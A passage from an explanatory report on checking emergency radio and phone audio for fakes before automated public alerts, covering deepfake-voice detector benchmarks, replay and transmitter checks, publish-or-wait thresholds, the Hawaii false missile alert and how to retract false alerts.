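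| Digital trunked radio with authentication | The radio held the right secret key when it joined | The agency's own system | Who held the radio, and whether the words are true |
| Encrypted radio | Intelligible speech once came from a radio with the right key, if the channel refuses unencrypted traffic | Radios with the same key | Which key holder spoke, and on some systems whether the message is a replay |
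| Volunteer or commercial stream | Usually none; an agency could sign its recordings | The app, if the agency signs | Whether the sound is complete and current, and whether its label is right |
| Aviation radio with a watermark (a research proposal) | The transmitter sent a valid tag | Controllers with suitable equipment | Who spoke, and with a fixed tag, whether someone copied it |
| Telephone call with caller ID authentication | A phone company vouches for the number to a stated degree | The receiving phone company, and the call centre if it gets the result | Who is calling, whether the voice is synthetic, and whether the report is true |

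## Detecting fabricated audio and unusual transmissions

When a channel doesn't verify who sent a message, the operator of an automated alerting system can still look for signs that the message is fabricated. The audio may contain traces of a speech generator, the radio signal may come from an unexpected place, or the words may not fit how the agency works. Any of these is a reason to hold the message and check it, though none is likely to be conclusive alone. A message that shows none of these signs can still be false.

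### How to read a detector's error rates

A synthetic-voice detector gives each clip a score, and the operator picks a threshold that separates the clips to accept from the clips to flag. Suppose that higher scores mean more genuine-sounding speech, as in *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025). At a threshold t, the two error rates are:

missed fakes = fakes that score above t / all fakes

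false alarms = genuine clips that score below t / all genuine clips

Raising the detection threshold t catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5% misses 5% of fakes and flags 5% of genuine clips.

The EER is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will behave in use. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), an account of the latest round of a long-running research competition, gives two reasons. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, without knowing which clips are fake, and the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. One entry in the competition was the best at separating fakes from genuine speech, but its scores were on an unsuitable scale, so at many preset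 thresholds it would have accepted or rejected every clip. A simple rescaling greatly reduced the problem, but a buyer who saw only the EER would not have known about it. Operators should ask for both error rates at the threshold the product will use.

### Tests of synthetic-voice detectors

Most recent detectors start from a large model trained on many hours of ordinary speech, which developers then train further on genuine and synthetic examples. The detector learns whatever differences separate the two groups, so the important test is how well it works on generators and recordings unlike those in its training data.

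The ASVspoof 5 organisers tested four of their leading systems on speech from five other datasets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 existing test sets into a public ranking. A detector from the Amphion Team, described in *Teffic-Audio* (2026), later took first place in that ranking.

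Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, ranks commercial and open detectors on clips whose labels it keeps private. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes the October 2026 results. In the test closest to an emergency call, 80 people staged genuine and fraudulent phone calls for Microsoft researchers (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025, *On Deepfake Voice Detection*).

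| Test | Speech | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Audiobook readings, and fakes from 16 methods absent from the training data | EER of 3.3% to 4.3% for four leading systems, but 6.9% to 26.6% on the five other datasets |
| Chandra and colleagues | Clips from social media and fact-checkers, in 42 languages | Best commercial detector: 89% accuracy, with 84% of fakes caught |
| *Teffic-Audio* | 14 public test sets | EER of 1.5% overall |
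| Selvarajan and colleagues | 4,524 short English clips, half of them from about 25 speech generators | Best detector: three errors, with false alarms on 0.1% of genuine clips |
| Delgado and colleagues | 2,263 segments of staged phone calls | With false alarms at 1%, one detector caught 88.2% of fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker |

Unfamiliar material reduces detectors' performance the most. Chandra and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three open detectors that had scored 0.99 or 1.00 on their original test data scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on the 2024 clips. Training on part of the new collection brought them back to about 0.9, so much of the failure came from outdated training examples.

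That study probably slightly overstates the performance of commercial detectors, because when the researchers could not trace a clip's origin, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. *Teffic-Audio* has a similar weakness, because its training data included the official training portions of some of the benchmarks.

Detectors have improved quickly on clean recordings. The lowest error rate in the Podonos ranking fell from 1.95% in May 2026 to 0.07% in October. Selvarajan and colleagues work for the winning company, Neural Defend, and submitted its answers themselves, but Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* reports the same 99.93% accuracy. The genuine half of the test is fairly easy because it consists of read speech from three well-known public collections.

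Buyers should be cautious about the other detectors in the ranking. One commercial product flagged 53.7% of genuine clips, and another missed 30.5% of fakes. Nine of the 11 publicly downloadable detectors had an accuracy between 48% and 63%, on a test where guessing would give 50%. Some products also declined to score some files, up to 17% of them. Radio messages are often very short, so an operator should find out how many of them a detector declines to score and should never treat an unscored message as genuine.

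Tests of deepfake audio detectors soon go out of date as new speech generators are released. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (January 2026) noted that the main public benchmarks, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, lacked speech from several generators released in 2024 and 2025.

### Telephone and radio sound

The Microsoft calls are a demanding test because the callers' recordings were all new to the detectors and the sound was only telephone quality. A small model trained on fakes sent through real phone calls did better than models almost 90 times its size that had no such training. For a call centre, a supplier's collection of realistic training calls may therefore matter more than the size of its model. Podonos has prepared telephone versions of its clips, but had published no results for them when Selvarajan and colleagues wrote.

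None of the tests in the table used two-way radio, where there are several reasons to expect worse results.

Radio removes high frequencies that can help detectors spot synthetic speech. *Listening Between the Lines* (2024) cites earlier work by the same team in which the band above 6,000 Hz was the most important for this task. Audio with 8,000 samples per second, a common rate for telephone speech, can't carry anything above 4,000 Hz. In *SONAR* (2025), reducing the sampling rate from 16,000 to 4,000 samples per second raised a detector's equal error rate from about 6% towards 50%. Retraining on narrowband audio restored most of the accuracy.

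Radio is also noisy. According to *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023), air traffic radio can easily have a signal-to-noise ratio below 15 decibels. Background noise lowered the accuracy of Chandra and colleagues' retrained detectors by about 8 percentage points.

Compression may cause the most trouble, because it can make genuine speech look fake. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found more errors at lower data rates, and with two of the codecs, most errors were genuine speech classified as fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that the most fragile detectors were those that had learned in training to treat traces of a codec as a sign of fakery. Digital police radios pose a related problem because they send a compact description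 of the voice, which the receiver uses to rebuild the sound. A genuine officer's voice is therefore partly computer-made before anyone records it.

A synthetic voice can also be legitimate. Some fire departments dispatch crews with an automated computer voice, so a perfect synthetic-voice detector would correctly flag every one of those messages as synthetic, but the flags would be useless as warnings of spoofing.

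An operator can measure a detector's false-alarm rate without making any fakes, by running archived genuine transmissions from its own channels through it. If 3,000 of them produce no flags, the actual rate is probably below 0.1%, by the same rule of thumb that applies to testing AI call takers. Measuring missed fakes is harder because it requires synthetic speech compressed in the same way as the genuine transmissions, on equipment that can't transmit.

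### Replays and adversarial audio

*EchoFake* (2025) introduced a dataset of replayed human voices and found these recordings particularly hard to detect because they contain no synthetic speech. Replay detectors instead look for the traces that a loudspeaker, a room and a second microphone leave on the sound.

*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to judge separately whether a voice is human and whether it is a replayed recording. On EchoFake recordings with unfamiliar conditions, its equal error rate was 3.05%, compared with 11.86% for the dataset's original detector. On the team's own Chinese recordings, it recognised 97% of replayed fakes from unfamiliar generators, but only 83% when the playback or recording devices were unfamiliar and 74% when both were. It did much worse on a third dataset, so its performance is hard to predict on radio, where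 a genuine message may include another radio's loudspeaker in the background.

Searching an archive may work better for an alerting system, because a replay repeats an earlier transmission that the operator may still have. The search has to allow for innocent copies, since neighbouring receivers often upload the same call at nearly the same time. But a match from last month, with the same pauses and background sounds, would be very suspicious.

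Detectors of adversarial audio are less mature. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 800 hours of attacks on speaker verification, software that checks whether two clips come from the same person. The paper's detector learned only from genuine speech and flagged whatever differed from it. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly flagged 11.2% of genuine clips and missed the same share of attacks. A simpler version raised false alarms on 8.0% of genuine speech from a familiar collection and 65.7% from another. These attacks did not target speech recognition, so the figures are only a rough guide for scanner apps, but a detector that flagged one genuine message in nine would be unusable on a busy channel.

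A check that takes fewer resources is to transcribe the clip again with an unrelated model, since a hidden change made to fool one speech model often fails on another. On noisy radio the two transcripts often differ anyway, so the comparison should cover only the words that would trigger a serious alert, such as "shooting".

### Voice forensics and false maydays

The US Coast Guard has tried to learn about hoax callers from their voices, partly because it had trouble finding them. The Maritime Executive's *USCG Uses Voice Analytics to Fight Hoax Distress Calls* reported that many went unpunished because investigators could not locate transmitters offshore. In an interview in Marine Industry News' *The US coast guard gets 150 hoax calls a year*, a Coast Guard official said that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had helped establish whether several calls came from the same person.

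The researchers also estimate callers' personal traits. CCICADA's *To Thwart Hoax Distress Calls, the Coast Guard R&D Center Has Partnered* (2016), from a research consortium involved in the project, lists age, gender and ethnicity among the traits that a recording can reveal. In *Profiling Hoax Callers*, Singh, Keshet and Hovy (2016) make the case for such profiling, which would also apply to bomb threats and swatting. The software could also use background sound to help show whether someone who claimed to be on a boat was in a house, according to Axios' *An end to phone pranking*.

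The background check and the comparison between calls seem the most useful for an alerting system because they concern whether the story is true or the caller is a known hoaxer. A caller's age or ethnicity is not evidence of either and should play no part in deciding whether to believe a report. Rita Singh, who leads the Carnegie Mellon team, told Professional Mariner to think of the method as describing a caller rather than identifying one. A project partner told Soundings, a boating magazine, that much of the technology was still undeveloped.

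Hoaxers were still difficult to identify in 2024, several years after those comments. In *Coast Guard continues to investigate hoax distress calls near Baltimore*, West (2024) released a six-second recording of two false maydays and asked whether anyone recognised the voice. Even when voice forensics succeeds, it may come too late to stop an alert.

### Locating and recognising the transmitter

Direction finding locates a transmitter from its radio signal, regardless of the voice it carries. A directional antenna shows the bearing from which a signal arrives, and bearings from two or more places cross near the transmitter. Arrival times at different receivers can also be used to locate it. Radio travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches one receiver 10 microseconds before another, the transmitter is about 3 kilometres closer to the first receiver. Several such differences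 narrow down the position.

Tracing a sender this way requires very accurate clocks. A timing error of one millisecond, which would go unnoticed in a volunteer's feed, corresponds to 300 kilometres. Many police systems also use repeaters, which pick up a handheld radio's weak signal and rebroadcast it from a tower. A distant receiver then picks up the tower's signal, no matter who is speaking. Only the agency, or someone with receivers close enough to pick up the original signal, can use this method to trace the sender.

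A transmitter fingerprint could help detect an intruder's radio that uses a copied identifying number. Small differences between components affect, for example, how a radio's frequency settles after the user presses the talk button. A receiver that records the raw signal can compare this behaviour with earlier recordings of the agency's own radios, but scanner apps can't do this with ordinary audio files. The fingerprint can change with temperature, age and repairs, and a weak signal may blur it. An agency considering such a system should ask for tests that span several months and use more than one receiver.

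Identifying numbers are easier to check where the system provides them. The agency can look for numbers that are not in its inventory, belong to a lost radio, or appear at two distant sites almost at once. An app that receives the numbers can at least detect one it has not received before.

Unfamiliar radios are common in real disasters, when neighbouring agencies send help, so a rule that blocked every unknown radio could suppress warnings when they are most needed. Messages from unauthorised transmitters are also not always false, as the Pittsburgh case showed.

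### Checking the message against local records

Content checks ask whether a message makes sense for this agency, at this time and place. They compare the words with information that does not come from the transmission:

- **Place.** The address or junction should exist and lie within the agency's area. CrimeRadar's false alert in Columbia would have failed this check.
- **Unit.** The call sign should belong to a crew that is on duty and free to be where it claims to be. The agency's dispatch records can show this within seconds.
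- **Procedure.** A dispatcher normally acknowledges a call for help and sends someone. A report of a shooting that nobody answers is odd.

Departures from procedure deserve the least weight of the three. People under fire forget call signs, talk over each other and leave sentences unfinished, so an emergency may sound less orderly than a rehearsed hoax.

Poor transcripts also limit these checks. At the Indiana prototype's error rate of about one word in three, a five-word call sign and address would come through intact only about 13% of the time, assuming that errors are independent:

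(2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13

An exact comparison with a list of streets and units would then flag most genuine messages. Matching names by similar sound would flag fewer, but it might match a non-existent address to a real one. The operator should keep the original wording and measure how often a rule falsely flags archived messages before relying on it.

Relayed swatting calls and drills can pass every content check, so catching them takes evidence about the event itself.

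### An invented example with 10,000 transmissions a day

Fakes are probably rare on most channels, so most flagged messages may be genuine. As an invented example, suppose a system receives 10,000 transmissions a day and one fake every 100 days. Its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages.

In 100 days, the system receives one million transmissions. The detector flags about 10,000 genuine ones, or 100 a day, and catches 0.95 fakes on average. The chance that a flagged message is fake is

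0.95 / (0.95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.000095

About one flag in 10,500 would be a fake. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would work more than three hours a day and hear a fake about once every 105 days on average. By then, the reviewer would probably no longer be listening carefully.

Suppose only 20 messages a day, such as reports of a gunman, would trigger a severe alert, and the fake is always one of them. If the detector checks only those messages, it examines 2,000 over 100 days instead of a million.

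| Messages checked | False-alarm rate | False flags in 100 days | Chance that a flag is a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| Severe only | 1% | About 20 | 1 in 22 |
| Severe only | 0.1% | About 2 | 1 in 3 |
| Severe only | 10% | About 200 | 1 in 211 |

The detector is the same in the first two rows, but the reviewer now receives one false flag every five days. That workload is manageable, but 21 of every 22 flags are still wrong, so a flag should lead to a check rather than an automatic rejection.

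The last two rows show why the false-alarm rate should be measured separately on severe messages. The best detector in the Podonos ranking flagged 0.1% of genuine clips, but those clips were clean. Officers who report a shooting may be shouting or running, with sirens in the background. If these conditions raised the false-alarm rate to 10%, the detector would delay two genuine severe messages a day.

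The example is also optimistic in assuming that the detector catches 95% of all fakes. A synthetic-voice detector is not designed to flag a person who lies in their own voice. If half of the fakes were of that kind and the detector caught 95% of the rest, it would catch less than half of the total.

### Better generators and evidence beyond the voice

Pessimists argue that detectors will inevitably fall behind, because every improvement in speech generators removes some of the traces that detectors rely on. This view is consistent with the open detectors' sharp drop in performance on the 2024 clips and the older models' poor results in the Podonos ranking.

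The leading commercial detectors improved sharply during 2026 on speech from recent generators. In ASVspoof 5, teams that could train only on the competition's data found an old system that joins recorded fragments of speech the hardest to detect, and two modern generators the easiest. With large pretrained models, the old system became one of the easiest. A detector's familiarity with an attack seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the voice. Detectors will probably fail without updates, but training on new examples may let them keep up, at least on clear audio. For radio, poor channels look harder to overcome, because retraining cannot recover details that the channel has removed.

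Others reply that signal and content evidence does not depend on the voice, which is largely right. A perfect copy of an officer's voice doesn't change where the transmitter is, whether the crew is on shift or whether the street exists. The same evidence also works against human impostors, and the men who sent false calls on police radio in California around 2000 did not need voice cloning.

The app that publishes the alert may struggle to detect fabricated audio because it may have only a compressed recording, while the agency holds the duty roster and the best signal data. Someone who has listened to an open channel may also know enough to sound plausible.

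Independent evidence from any source still helps. In the invented example, a flagged severe message has a 1 in 22 chance of being fake. If the unit it names is also off duty, and this is 20 times as common among fakes as among genuine messages, the chance rises to almost 1 in 2. This holds only if the two signs have separate causes. Static, for example, can both distort a voice and garble a call sign, and then the second sign adds little.

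An agency with its own radio logs should start with identifying numbers and duty records, which are quick to check and don't become outdated when a new speech generator appears. A scanner app without that access will learn more by checking the places mentioned and looking for a response on the channel. In both cases, a synthetic-voice detector is worth adding for severe messages once it has performed well on genuine audio from the same channel. A call centre has more reason to use one, since the Microsoft results come from telephone calls, but a flag should never delay help.

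## Deciding when to publish and how to retract

Source checks and detectors usually give the operator only a probability that a message is true, so the operator has to decide whether to publish immediately or wait for another check.

### Publishing now or waiting

Let p be the probability that a report is true, and F the harm that a false alert would do. Let D be the harm of delay, meaning how much worse things would turn out if a true alert went out only after the check. Let c be the share of false reports that the check would catch. Publishing now does less expected harm than waiting if

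p × D > (1 − p) × c × F, or equivalently p > cF / (cF + D)

A call-taker who doubts a report chooses between sending help and not sending it. An alerting system can also wait a few minutes before publishing, which is easier to justify because D is usually much smaller than the harm of no warning at all. If the check sometimes blocks true reports, the harm of those lost warnings belongs on the left side too. If the check catches nothing, waiting is pointless, so the threshold falls to zero and the operator must choose between publishing and staying silent.

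As an invented example, suppose an app hears one report of a shooting outside a shop. A false alert would do 30 units of harm, a three-minute delay to a true one would do 10, and a three-minute check catches 80% of false reports. The threshold is

(0.8 × 30) / (0.8 × 30 + 10) = 24/34 ≈ 71%

If about half of such reports have turned out to be true, the app should wait for the check. But if the check took long enough for the delay to do 40 units of harm, the threshold for publishing would fall to about 38%, so the app should publish at once. Nobody has measured these harms, so an operator has to estimate them for each type of incident.

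The threshold for publishing an earthquake warning is very low, because a warning helps only in the seconds before the shaking arrives, and most people who get a false one only take cover briefly. The FCC lets mobile carriers skip its precise targeting rules for earthquake warnings, presumably because speed matters more. The low threshold doesn't help a scanner app, because the shaking has already begun by the time a firefighter mentions an earthquake on the radio.

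A wildfire allows more time, but in January 2025 Los Angeles County warned some residents late and others by mistake. An outside review found that a lack of resources and outdated policies had delayed evacuation warnings while homes were already burning, according to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). The Eaton and Palisades fires killed more than 30 people. On 9 January, a warning meant for people near the smaller Kenneth Fire went to nearly 10 million residents, a figure from the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025).

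The next day, county supervisor Janice Hahn called for the alert system to be switched off until someone found the fault (Office of Supervisor Janice Hahn, *Hahn Urges Fix for Critical Emergency Alert System*, 2025). That would have stopped true warnings as well as false ones during the fires. A letter from Los Angeles County (2025) describes a better solution, in which the state sent the county's alerts through its own system until 30 January.

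A reported shooting usually needs a high threshold for publication, at least on an app that alerts a whole town. Someone several streets away gains little from hearing three minutes sooner, while a false report can cause panic and bring armed police. When a university is warning people inside the building, waiting does far more harm, so the same report can justify an immediate alert there and a delay on the app.

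### The lasting cost of false alarms

A false alert may lead people to ignore the next one. Most of the evidence comes from US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms, and the findings conflict.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of tornado warnings in their counties. Where a larger share of past warnings had been false, people were less likely to have taken protective action. If the model measured that share in percentage points, as the size of the coefficient suggests, a ten-point increase was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. The researchers urged "significant caution". About 65% of respondents thought false alarms were rare in their area, and how common people thought they were did not predict whether they acted. If people hardly notice false alarms, something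 else about those counties may explain why people were less likely to act where more warnings had been false.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no link between actual false-alarm ratios for tornado warnings and whether people took cover, in four surveys totaling 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take cover. But the actual false-alarm ratio averaged about 87%, and some 30% of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. With so little variation, the surveys could have missed a real effect.

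In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter studied deaths and injuries instead. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but the records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

The effect is probably modest for tornado warnings but might be larger for a scanner app. A false tornado warning often comes with a real storm, and some of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed regarded such warnings as justified. When an app mishears a name as "shooter", there is no comparable danger to justify the alert. Nobody seems to have tested this, so an operator should add an allowance for lost trust to F but treat its size as uncertain.

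### What a second report adds

Corroboration is easiest to work out in odds, which are p / (1 − p). A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the report is true / chance of seeing it if the report is false

In the invented shooting example, suppose a second report would arrive within three minutes in 60% of real shootings and, by coincidence, in 6% of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 10, so a second report raises the odds from even to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%, which is well above the 71% threshold. If no second report arrives within three minutes, the odds fall to 0.40/0.94, a probability of about 30%.

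This holds only if the second source is independent. Suppose instead that with probability r the second source repeats the first whether or not it is true. The likelihood ratio becomes

(r + (1 − r) × 0.6) / (r + (1 − r) × 0.06)

| Chance that the second source just repeats the first | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the second report | Above the 71% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% | Yes |
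| 10% | 4.2 | 81% | Yes |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% | No |
| 100% | 1 | 50% | No |

Even a 10% chance of copying cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half. If the chance is above about 25%, a second report no longer justifies publishing in this example.

Copies of a single report can accumulate quickly. In autumn 2025, the neighbourhood network Nextdoor sent an alert about an active shooter at a federal facility in Boulder, Colorado. Police told Firehouse that Nextdoor's AI had picked up an old online post. Someone shared a screenshot on Reddit, and several residents called the dispatch centre. Software that counted sources could have treated the alert, the Reddit thread and the calls as separate reports, although they all traced back to the same post.

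A scanner app's alert can lead to radio traffic that seems to confirm it. If residents call the police about the alert and a dispatcher radios a patrol to check, the app picks up what sounds like a second report. Something close to this happened in Orange, Massachusetts, where CrimeRadar's false "shooter at Town Hall" alert prompted the police chief in neighbouring Athol to phone his counterpart. If he had radioed instead, the app could have picked up his call as a second report.

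When checking an alert, how a source knows about the event matters more than whether the source is human. Laura Haas, the computer scientist who spoke to the Athol Daily News, advised people to find "a source that is not an AI" before believing an AI. This is good advice, but a neighbour may only be repeating the app's alert. An operator can treat anything that appears after its own alert as a copy unless it adds a direct observation. It can also look for shared mistakes, since two posts with the same wrong street name probably have the same origin.

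### Ways to slow or limit an alert

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | Catches errors in minor alerts too | Costs a lot and delays useful news about roads and small fires |
| A person reviews severe alerts only | Spends attention where a false alert does most harm | Relies on software to recognise a severe alert |
| A short hold | Needs no staff, and gives dispatchers time to answer or correct the message | Makes every true alert late, and silence may only mean that the feed has dropped out |
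| Official confirmation | The agency can ask its own crews | Officials may be too busy to answer, or may know only what a hoaxer told them |
| An "unconfirmed" label | Causes no delay | People may overlook it, and a screenshot may cut it off |
| Limited reach, such as a few streets or a map pin without a notification | Alarms fewer people, and leaves fewer to correct | Someone just outside the area may need the warning, and reposts defeat the limit |

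Human review works less well if reviewers trust the software too much. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) compared pairs with individuals using an imperfect automated aid. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow the aid's wrong instructions and to miss problems it failed to flag. Training about this bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. A second reviewer who sees the same AI summary may therefore add little. Reviewers should listen to the clip and write down what they heard before they read the summary.

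Research on warning labels is not very encouraging either. In *Explicit Warnings Reduce but Do Not Eliminate the Continued Influence of Misinformation in Memory*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) told readers something false and later retracted it. A general warning that the media don't always check facts did little to reduce the false claim's influence. A detailed warning that people can still be influenced by retracted claims worked better, but did not eliminate the effect. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Implied Truth Effect* that people found false headlines without a warning more believable when other headlines carried one.

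CrimeRadar's disclaimer resembles the general warning, and Firehouse reports that it appears when a user opens an alert for details, so someone who reads only the notification may never see it. Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Firehouse that such systems need very strong disclaimers because people often think machines are more accurate than humans. A label such as "one radio message, no officer on scene yet" takes little effort to add and at least shows readers what is missing, but an operator shouldn't publish a doubtful report of a gunman just because it carries a label.

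For a reported mass shooting, a scanner app should normally hold the report briefly, have a reviewer listen to the clip, and send no notification until an independent source supports it. For a wildfire, it makes more sense to alert a small area at once and widen the alert as reports come in. Nextdoor has added verification for both mass shootings and wildfires. If it delays both kinds of alert equally, the delay is probably too long for wildfires.

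### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency falsely warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the FCC's preliminary account. A supervisor started an unannounced drill by phoning the warning officers, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and playing a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill".

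Officers who recognised the drill said afterwards that they had heard "exercise". The officer at the alert terminal reported hearing only that it was not a drill, and sent the alert. Officials initially said that an employee had chosen the wrong menu item, according to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii* (2018). The employee refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, but their final report concluded that the employee had believed the threat was real, as quoted in Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

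The case closely parallels spoofed audio, although nobody meant to deceive the public. A recording on a phone line was mistaken for a military warning, and a public alert followed two minutes later. Pacific Command knew there was no missile, so a call to it would have exposed the mistake.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 a.m. | The supervisor plays the recording |
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
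| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign that the alert is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:13 to 8:26 | Staff contact counties and broadcasters while calls from the public jam the agency's lines |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on social media that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor shares the post, having been unable to earlier because he did not know his password |
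| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | The agency calls the federal emergency agency, FEMA, and gets through on the second try |
| 8:31 | An official logs in and starts preparing the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, radio and television |

The agency knew within two minutes that the alert was false. Staff met 18 minutes later to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems, and the correction went out 18 minutes after that. Agreeing with FEMA on the type of message took only 45 seconds. Most of the delay occurred because the agency had never expected to send a false alert and so had no plan for correcting one.

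The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" It used the same wording for tests, so the officer could not tell from the prompt that this alert was live. The agency also did not require a second person to agree. A second officer would probably have stopped this alert, since others in the room had understood the recording correctly. The agency has since required two officers for every alert and test, and prepared a template for corrections.

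The FCC's final report recommended a second sign-off for alerts that affect much of the population, confirmation prompts with specific wording, and written procedures for false alerts, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). The FCC also found that none of the Hawaii agency's staff reported using the priority phone services meant to get calls through in an emergency. An operator's correction plan should therefore assume ordinary phone lines will be busy.

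### Withdrawing an alert

Cancelling an alert and correcting it are separate steps. When Hawaii cancelled its alert at 8:12, equipment stopped repeating the message, but the cancellation did not notify people who had already received it. Ontario took 108 minutes to correct a false nuclear alert in 2020, even longer than Hawaii took, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro (2025).

Any trained person on duty should be able to stop an alert from spreading without waiting for a manager. An "all clear" needs more care, because a false one can send people back into danger. Before issuing an all clear, the operator can quickly send a message saying that it is checking the alert and cannot confirm it. That message is true whatever the check finds, so staff can write a template in advance.

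The correction should go to everyone who received the alert, through the same channel. Hawaii's social media post reached the public 25 minutes before the official correction, so other channels are worth using too. But as Fiesler told Firehouse, a correction won't reach everyone who saw a false claim, even if the first person to post the claim also posts the correction.

Apps often just delete the post. A Boulder police spokesperson objected that this doesn't tell people whether anything happened. Ecker and colleagues found that the detailed warning worked better when readers also got another explanation of events, so a correction should state that the alert was wrong and what the app misheard. If someone spoofed the audio, it should state that the message did not come from the agency.

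Letting a false alert fade without a retraction leaves people hiding from a gunman who doesn't exist, though it may protect the system's reputation for a while. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be a false alarm, and people in their survey thought false alarms were much rarer than they were.

Alerts may keep reaching people even after a prompt correction. In Los Angeles, staff cancelled the county-wide alert and sent a clarification, yet some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. These were accidental replays of genuine alerts, and the county's letter says the likely cause was phone equipment that had stored the messages and sent them when its power returned. The county now puts the date and time in the text of each message so people can recognise an old one. A scanner app should do the same, because screenshots of its alerts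 can circulate long after a correction.

The county also had trouble deciding who could issue a warning. According to Los Angeles County's summary of the outside review (2025), the county's policies were unclear and contradictory about who had authority over evacuations. An operator should put in writing who may publish, who may cancel and who takes over when they are away.

### Legal duties after a false alert

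US radio, television and cable operators must email the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that they have sent the public a false EAS alert. FindLaw's *Prohibition of false or deceptive EAS transmissions* (2025) gives the text of the rule. The 24 hours start when the operator has "actual knowledge" of the false alert, so a station that never checks for false alerts may never have to report one. The rule encourages state and local governments to report false alerts they learn of but doesn't require it, and it sets no deadline for telling the audience.

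In *Amendment of Part 11 of the Commission's Rules* (2018), the FCC cited the Hawaii alert's effect on public confidence as one reason for the reporting duty. Cable groups had called the idea burdensome and questioned its purpose. New York City's emergency managers wanted stations to also report immediately to the affected state or local governments. Their version would have helped more during an incident, since the local 911 centre has to answer the calls.

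Scanner apps are not EAS participants, so this reporting duty doesn't apply to them. The rule's ban on transmitting the official alert tones, or an imitation, outside a real emergency or an authorised exception may still matter to them, because it covers any person. App designers should avoid notification sounds that resemble the tones.

A person whom an alert wrongly links to a crime might sue for defamation, and a company that advertises checks it doesn't make could face a consumer protection case. In the United States, online services have broad protection from liability for content that others supply, but an app that writes its own summaries probably has a weaker claim to that protection than one that only plays the audio. A disclaimer may help a company's defence without settling the case. The rules vary by state and country, so an operator should get legal advice before launch. It should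 also keep a record of what each alert was based on, who approved it and when any correction went out.
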